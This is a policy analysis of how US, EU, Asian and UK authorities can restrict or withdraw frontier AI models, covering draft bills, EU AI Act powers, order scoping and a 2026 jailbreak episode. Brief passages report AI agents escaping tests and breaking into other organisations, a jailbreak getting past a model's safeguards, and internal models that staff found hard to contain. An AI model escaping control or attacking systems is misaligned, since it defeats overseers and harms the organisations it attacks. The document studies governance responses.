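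Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act also has a blocking power but no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, it would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE draft would go well beyond individual models by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

### How an emergency order would work under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

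- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This is easier to prove than it sounds because the harm itself does not have to be present. An official could act against a model that gives criminals a new weapon without showing that anyone plans to use the weapon soon.

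The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
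4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. It can apply to everyone or only to certain users, uses or means of access. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, but only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A developer that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to 10 years in prison.

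The hearing is the weakest safeguard, because the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, reviews the Secretary's own order. The developer cannot go to court until there is a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A provisional order that lapses after 45 days might therefore never face ordinary judicial review.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could claim a different ground. The June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so the Commerce Department might defend a similar letter as ordinary export control. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

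### Approval in advance or proof of imminent danger

The case for prior approval rests on timing and information. Before release, no customer depends on the model, so a delay is less disruptive than a shutdown. Once open weights are released, a government can no longer act effectively. The developer also knows the most about the model, which is a reason to make the developer show that it is safe. Republican Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use, in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in its letter that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

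Prior approval might even help developers. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer in OpenAI's position with GPT-5.6 could then rely on a statute, instead of facing a request it felt unable to refuse.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement will have little force unless CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Too few testers could mean either long delays or careless approvals. The paper suggests that, with only about five leading laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. That supports the approach in the SAFE draft over the private verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. But testing before release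 will not find everything. CAISI and UK AISI both examined Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still found a way past them within two days of launch.

The main argument for requiring proof of imminent catastrophe is that it limits abuse of power. A regulator that must approve every model can delay one because its developer has displeased the White House. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since a court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. Requiring the government to convince a judge also protects customers, including defenders, from losing a useful model because of a misunderstanding.

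The drawback is that the government may have to wait until the danger is obvious. Officials may hold classified evidence that is hard to present in court, and a jailbreak can spread within hours. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

The draft also sets a stricter condition for government intervention than Amodei proposed a few months earlier. In an essay published days before the June letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", as Rozenshtein recounts. He asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but an unacceptable risk need not be imminent or catastrophic. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, though the wording it called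 "not precise enough" was about overriding state laws.

The better rule probably depends on whether the model has already been released. Before release, it is reasonable to make the developer show that its model is safe, as long as the regulator has a deadline. After release, a shutdown does more damage, so the government should have to justify it. Officials still need to be able to act before a full hearing, which is a reason to allow a short emergency order that a judge reviews within days. The FRONTIER Act allows a short order but delays the judge's review for too long.

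### What each proposal would have allowed in June 2026

Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. The government might well have granted it, since Commerce Department agencies had reportedly approved the launch. Amazon's finding came after the launch, so the government's response would have depended on how quickly the regulator could suspend an approval.

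The SAFE AI Act would have let the Commerce Secretary halt the model on 12 June if he judged the danger serious and immediate. Government evaluators inside Anthropic could also have tried to reproduce Amazon's finding that day, which might have shown whether an order was necessary. But the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the evaluators were among the delayed measures, the Secretary would be able to halt a model more than a year before he had the staff best placed to advise him on whether to do so.

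The FRONTIER Act would also have allowed an order on 12 June, but possibly not against Fable 5. The July text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. He did not say whether Fable 5 exceeded the threshold. Regulators could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the bill would cover fewer leading models as developers learned to train them with less computing power.

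If the bill did cover Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have openly suspended it for everyone instead of doing so through a restriction on foreigners. A provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the actual one. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, Lutnick would have had to decide by 12 July, and the order would have lapsed a week after his decision unless he replaced it with a final one. Anthropic would also have received the government's reasons and the information behind them, which it complained in June of not having.

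Lutnick would have found a final order much harder to justify, because nothing published about Amazon's report suggests a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have argued that the help Fable 5 gave was already publicly available, because rival models could find the same flaws. The government could have pointed to a separate clause of the bill, which excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is not another general-purpose AI model. That suggests the drafters did not want developers to defend a dangerous model by citing another one.

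Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to go to court first. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so Fable 5 could in principle have gone offline the same night. The government would probably have lost on the public evidence, but might have won if the NSA had stronger evidence and was willing to show it to a judge.

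## Powers in the European Union and other countries

The European Union already has the power that the bills before Congress would create. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, although the Commission has not yet done so. Other governments have blocked particular AI services within days, using privacy and content laws that were not written with cyberattacks or weapons in mind.

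### The steps of the EU procedure

The AI Act treats a model separately from a system built on it, such as the ChatGPT app. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents among these risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

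An intervention can begin with a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's online text of Article 90. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, or 31 on a full panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office can also act without an alert.

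The AI Office can ask the developer for documents and other information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 92, it can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk without first asking for information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the weights. They can also make the developer turn off logging so it cannot watch the tests. American testers, by contrast, mostly depend on the developer's agreement.

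The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of these steps. If, during a dialogue about possible measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. It can reopen the matter if the developer breaks its promise.

Finally, under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act calls this a request, but it is effectively an order because a developer that ignores it can be fined.

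Under Article 93, the Commission can demand mitigation only after an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission would therefore need more evidence to demand a better filter than to take the model off the market. EU judges would probably reject that reading, because the principle of proportionality requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works.

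Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions.

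### The emergency power

Since 10 August, the implementing regulation has also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation does not limit how long the measures last, and it does not expressly give the developer a hearing first.

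A dangerous capability alone would not meet the second condition. In a case like Fable 5, the Commission would have to argue that the jailbreak showed Anthropic had failed to reduce a systemic risk. Anthropic could answer that it had tested the safeguards extensively before launch and that the Act does not require them to be perfect. The Commission would have a much stronger case against a developer that had skipped testing or hidden a known universal jailbreak.

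Developers may also be able to challenge the emergency power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed rules for evaluations and set safeguards for fining proceedings. A developer could argue that neither provision lets the Commission give itself a new power to block models. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it withdraw a model, and that an interim measure only brings that decision forward. That reply is weaker if the Commission has not yet met the requirements of Article 93.

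### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

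Later amendments did not weaken those powers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101.

So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

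In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests over the summer and attacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

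The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research and that both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over a model until its developer puts it on the market.

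In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to go further. They call for the "full escalation ladder", up to market removal and fines, and warn that the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations. Checking those declarations takes staff, and one of the groups, Pour Demain, has recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

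### Action against an application

If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, an EU country can remove the tool without restricting the model. *Article 79* of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure. A national market surveillance authority evaluates a system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally ban the system in that country. If neither the Commission nor another EU country objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system too.

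The Omnibus moved the best-known chatbots out of this procedure. Under the amended Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against a system that a developer builds on its own model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An Italian authority worried about ChatGPT would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office also gained powers to inspect companies' premises in the EU and copy their records (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*).

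An official has to decide whether to withdraw the model or a single application based on where the danger comes from. Withdrawing one application does little about a model that can write working exploits, because attackers can use the model through other products. If the danger comes from how one company uses the model, withdrawing the model would penalize every other company that uses it.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

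Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to get a leading chatbot taken offline. On 20 March 2023, a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante used its emergency powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to respond, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

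In April the Garante published a list of conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age, with a fuller age-verification system to follow. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

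The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked DeepSeek about its chatbot's use of personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

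South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app by agreement with the company. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the app did not fully comply with South Korean privacy law and was sending data to the Chinese company ByteDance. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the commission's recommendation, but existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The commission also recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred.

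None of these actions concerned a dangerous capability, and they did not remove DeepSeek's models from either country. Anyone could still download the weights and run them on a local server, which would also have kept the data out of China. The restrictions were therefore suited to protecting privacy, but they would have done almost nothing to stop people from using a model that could help build a weapon.

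### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The Grok cases were closer to a failure of safeguards. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep out prohibited content.

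Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok the next day. The regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January and found that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. It cited a section of the Communications and Multimedia Act that makes transmitting obscene content an offence.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and continued to monitor it. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised further measures in writing, but warned that it would block Grok again if the violations returned. The Fable 5 order ended on similar terms, since the government there also restored access in return for better safeguards and kept the threat of renewed action.

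The EU also began with content law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. A similar case could now lead to action under the AI Act without proof of a systemic risk.

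### What the United Kingdom could do

No British law appears to let a minister withdraw a model simply because it is dangerous. UK AISI can test a model if the developer agrees, but it cannot compel access or order a change. The British government therefore has to rely on laws with other purposes:

- The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data under the Data Protection Act 2018, much as the Garante did.
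- Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service. The act covers services on which users share content or search the web, so it may miss a simple chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.
- Export rules let the government tell a British exporter that it needs a licence for unlisted software or technology that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an embargoed country. This could stop a developer in London from sending weights to certain customers.
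- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

Only the emergency act could plausibly cover a sudden cyber danger from a hosted American model. Ministers did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably ask the developer first. Britain has just as little control over a decision to withdraw a model, since its request for an exemption from the June order failed.

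### What China could do

China has more direct power over public AI services. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the provider of a service that could shape public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators can order a company to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration can also have technical measures taken against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

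These rules deal mainly with illegal content, data and discrimination, but they also forbid endangering national security, a phrase broad enough to include hacking. They do not cover models that companies develop or use internally without offering them to the Chinese public. Chinese officials can also summon a company's managers for talks, and a company that needs their approval for its next product has good reason to cooperate.

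Chinese officials could use the country's Export Control Law of 2020 to keep a model from foreigners. Article 12 allows them to notify an exporter that it needs a licence for goods, technology or services that may endanger national security, even if no control list mentions them. This power resembles an American is-informed letter, but it explicitly covers services, which gives China a clearer basis for restricting hosted access. Officials could also use Article 12 to stop a company such as Moonshot AI from publishing a model's weights.

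### Speed, reasons and the right to reply

Privacy and communications regulators have acted about as quickly as the US government did in June, and they usually explained themselves better in public.

| Action | Speed | Reasons given | Chance to reply beforehand | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Anthropic | About a day after officials heard of the finding | Private letter with few details | Telephone calls the same day | Foreign persons everywhere; in practice, all users |
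| EU demand under Article 93 | Untested, probably months | EU law requires a reasoned decision | General right to be heard; dialogue is optional | EU market |
| EU interim measure | Untested, possibly days | Urgent risk and apparent infringement | Not specified | EU market |
| Italy, ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | Published order | None; 20 days to respond afterwards | Users in Italy |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Two days after the first questions | Published order | Written answers | Users in Italy |
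| South Korea, DeepSeek | About two weeks after the first questions | Published findings | DeepSeek agreed to the pause | New downloads in South Korea |
| Malaysia, Grok | Eight days after the first notice | Public statement | Replies to two notices | Users in Malaysia |

The national actions were fast partly because of their subject matter. The Garante could judge OpenAI's privacy notice by reading it, but a finding about a model's hacking skills has to be checked with the kind of testing that took UK AISI months to prepare. The Commission's slower procedure allows time for such tests, but it could also give an attacker time to make considerable use of a dangerous model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still weighing written answers in early December.

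Under the EU procedure, developers have the strongest rights before a fine and weaker rights before an urgent withdrawal, which may hurt them more. According to the preamble reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act and can cancel or change a fine.

### When the model is hosted abroad

A government can regulate a foreign model if the developer sells it locally, even when all the servers are elsewhere. The European Commission applies the AI Act's model rules to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. DeepSeek's answer to the Garante would therefore not exempt a company from these rules if it offers its model to European customers.

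Enforcement is easier against a company with offices and customers in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic have both in Europe, so a fine or a ban would harm their business. If a company has no local offices, officials can ask app stores to remove its product, tell internet providers to block its website, or forbid local cloud companies to host it. These measures stop casual users, but a determined user can buy access through a foreign reseller or use a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

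Removing a model from one market is a particularly poor response to a cyber danger. If the Commission withdrew an American model from the EU, European defenders would lose access to it, but a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. Privacy orders avoid this problem because they protect the same people whose access they restrict.

A foreign government can still have an effect beyond its jurisdiction if the developer prefers to fix the model for everyone. Anthropic added its new classifier for users worldwide, though only the American government had demanded a change. If the developer refuses, officials would need help from its home government, which has power over the servers and the people who run them.

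## Deciding what an order covers and carrying it out

An official with the legal power to act still has to decide how much of a model to withdraw, and from whom. Attackers can still use the dangerous capability if the order is too narrow, while an order that is too broad takes a useful tool from people who pose no danger, as happened to many in June 2026.

### The choices of scope

An order involves several choices, including how much of a model to restrict and for which users. The June letter, for example, applied to each model as a whole, with or without safeguards, and to all foreign users, new and existing.

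| Scope | What it stops | What it costs | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Copies going to other companies or countries | Foreign engineers and overseas data centres may lose the model | Inspect transfer logs and staff permissions |
| Hosted access | Use through the provider and its resellers | Customers' products may break | Send test requests on every platform |
| One capability | Help with one kind of dangerous task | The filter also blocks some harmless requests | Repeat the reported technique, with variations |
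| Whole model | Every use, including dangers nobody has found yet | All the model's useful work | Confirm that the model answers no requests |
| Guarded version only | Public misuse through a failed safeguard | The public loses the model, but vetted defenders keep theirs | Test ordinary accounts |
| Unguarded version only | Misuse or resale by approved organisations | Defenders lose their strongest tool | Look for active accounts on that version |
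| New users only | Attackers who have not signed up yet | Newcomers have to wait | Try to open an account, and watch for resale of old ones |
| All users | Attackers who already have accounts, too | Everyone loses access at once | Look for any remaining traffic |
| By nationality | Use by foreigners, if the provider can identify them | Allies, foreign staff and mixed teams lose access | Check identity documents, which takes time |
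| By place | Casual use from certain countries | Honest users there lose access | Check internet addresses, which users can disguise |
| By vetted list | Use by anyone officials have not approved | Small firms may wait longest, and officials can play favourites | Compare active accounts with the list |

The type of danger should determine most of these choices. If officials fear that a foreign state will obtain the whole model, they should restrict the weights. They should limit access to the model if the concern is a jailbreak, because the attacker only needs the model's answers.

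Blocking one capability makes sense if a filter can recognise the danger. Fable 5's original classifiers affected only a small share of sessions, and a stricter filter would affect more, but still far fewer than a shutdown. Withdrawing the whole model makes more sense if testers can get past every filter or if nobody knows how far the danger extends.

A limit on new users can delay misuse while a technique is still confidential, because the provider can watch the accounts it already has. Once the technique is public, the limit does little, since attackers may already have an account or be able to buy one.

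### How the June order reached too far

An email address and a payment card do not show a person's citizenship. One business account may serve hundreds of employees, and software can send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig points out that a limit on foreigners extends to internal tools and automated agents that pass prompts to the model. Anthropic had no quick way to identify which users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone.

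Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been faster, but it would not have met the letter's terms, which also covered foreigners in the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, called that part of the order "just absurd". If Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown, as The Wall Street Journal's account suggests, a limit on foreigners was an indirect way to get one. The limit also affected two groups he could have exempted on the first day.

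Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign staff work with Mythos 5, but Mayer Brown notes that it offered no exemption for Fable 5. For four more days, foreign engineers at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the less guarded model, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was repairing. Anthropic has not said how much this slowed the repair.

The order also cut off outside testers who could have helped. According to Xander Davies of UK AISI, quoted in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), the institute's testers got Fable 5 to give harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps. Few people were better placed to attack a new safeguard, but Anthropic needed a licence to give them access because they worked for a foreign government.

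The other group was the defenders who used Mythos 5. The jailbreak gave them nothing new, because Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards for them. Mowshowitz went slightly too far in arguing that even a good reason to take down Fable 5 was no reason to take down Mythos 5. The government said it feared diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a spy would gain more from the model without those safeguards. This fear justified a check on Anthropic's overseas partners, but it was a weak reason to cut off an American bank.

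Officials also knew that defenders wanted more access. In a letter of 13 May, lawmakers asked National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to expand "controlled defensive access" to such tools (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). A month later, Cairncross helped decide how to respond to Amazon's finding. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, so the government could have exempted the American ones by name in its first letter rather than two weeks later.

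### Effects on customers and defenders

The best-documented customer is Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued. According to TechRadar's *The US government is being sued for executive order restricting foreign access*, it was adding Fable 5 to products that draft and manage legal cases, and it employed developers in Canada. Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from the rest, so a restriction on foreigners can disrupt an American firm's work.

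Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The allegation would have been hard to prove, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models remained available.

Security experts worried mainly about defence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Signatories included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. They added that Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security workers had joked about them on launch day. Defense One (2026) reported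 that they asked for transparent enforcement in future cases, with "appropriate time given to remediate".

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, and later reports gave a total above 170. The signatures show how widely experts shared the concern, but they do not measure harm. The letter came out two days after the order, too soon for anyone to know whether attacks had succeeded because defenders lacked the models. Some experts also feared that, to avoid a similar order, developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. One observed drawback is that Anthropic's new classifier blocks some harmless coding requests, though the size of this effect is unknown.

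Stamos also told The Verge, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. He gave no figures and was campaigning against the order, but these were sensible precautions. A company can sign a backup contract and still buy American models. IANS's *Fable and Mythos Return, Industry Questions Remain* (2026) similarly recommended in July that customers plan for disruptions.

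Forecasts of lasting commercial damage have a mixed record. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the order would have a "chilling effect" on research. He also expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. The settlement took two more weeks, and no second public order against Anthropic's models followed. A forecaster at FutureSearch judged in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) that most of the damage to Anthropic's expected value was gone once the order ended. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than the forecaster expected. However, investors' confidence is poor evidence of how the order affected Anthropic's customers, who bore the disruption themselves.

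### Effects on allies

British officials spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt their country. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction worldwide than for Britain alone. An administration official told The New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical".

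Officials had some reason to refuse a general exemption for British nationals and companies. If the problem was an unsafe jailbreak, British users could exploit it as easily as anyone else, and a Chinese agency could try to buy access through a British company. But this does not explain why officials could not exempt a few known organisations, such as UK AISI or a hospital network's security team.

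Allied leaders responded by talking about other suppliers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries needed to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Both statements of intent came within a week of the order, but building a rival to a frontier model takes far longer.

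Leaders at the G7 summit that week also discussed giving trusted allied countries or companies access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of 26 June, but the institutions reportedly on his list were American.

### Downloaded weights and foreign models

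An order on deployment has no effect on copies of a model that other people run. A company can download a Chinese open-weight model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory (Smalley, 2026).

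The committees' Republican chairmen compare the problem to Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a government that wanted to remove an open-weight model would first have to learn which companies were running it. Each company could then take months to replace it.

Foreign open-weight models also limit how long an order can keep an ability out of reach. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

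The committee did not name the developer in its summary of the finding, and American developers compete with Zhipu. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology also found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag is in line with UK AISI's estimate for open models in general, but it is worrying that Zhipu appears to have matched one of the unusually large jumps of April 2026.

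Zhipu's place on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what other companies may export to it, but does not stop it from publishing model weights in China. According to public reports cited by the committee, a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. An order against a hosted American model would not have stopped that attack, and it could have made it harder for the banks to defend themselves.

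### Models that developers use internally

Withdrawing a model from customers may leave it running inside the company that made it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, and her sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want the companies to stop training new ones.

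The public can't jailbreak a model that only employees can use, but the model can still escape a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The June order affected a small part of Anthropic's internal use, because it covered foreign employees, while their American colleagues could keep using both models. An order aimed at loss of control would need different terms. It could bar the developer from connecting the model to the internet, giving it new tasks or training it further, while letting a small team study it in isolation. Officials would need inspectors on site to check compliance, because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access.

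### The first 72 hours

For a hosted model, officials and the provider could follow the sequence below. The times are rough targets that depend on preparation, especially a list of defenders agreed in advance. If a universal jailbreak is already circulating, the provider should suspend the public version at once and complete the other steps afterwards.

1. **Preserve the evidence (hours 0 to 2).** The provider stops deleting the relevant logs. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which would let it look for earlier use of a reported technique. Officials give the details to the provider's engineers and authorise any foreign staff needed for the repair.

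2. **Block the dangerous behaviour (hours 2 to 8).** The first filter will be crude. If the technique resembles ordinary programming work, as Amazon's did, the provider can temporarily filter a wider category, such as all programming requests, and leave other uses alone.

3. **Send blocked requests to an older model (hours 2 to 8).** Customers' software then keeps working. Testers should try the technique on the older model first, to see what an attacker could still get from it. In June, a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 would not have hidden the flaws in Amazon's report, but it would have kept the technique from unlocking any abilities that only Fable 5 had.

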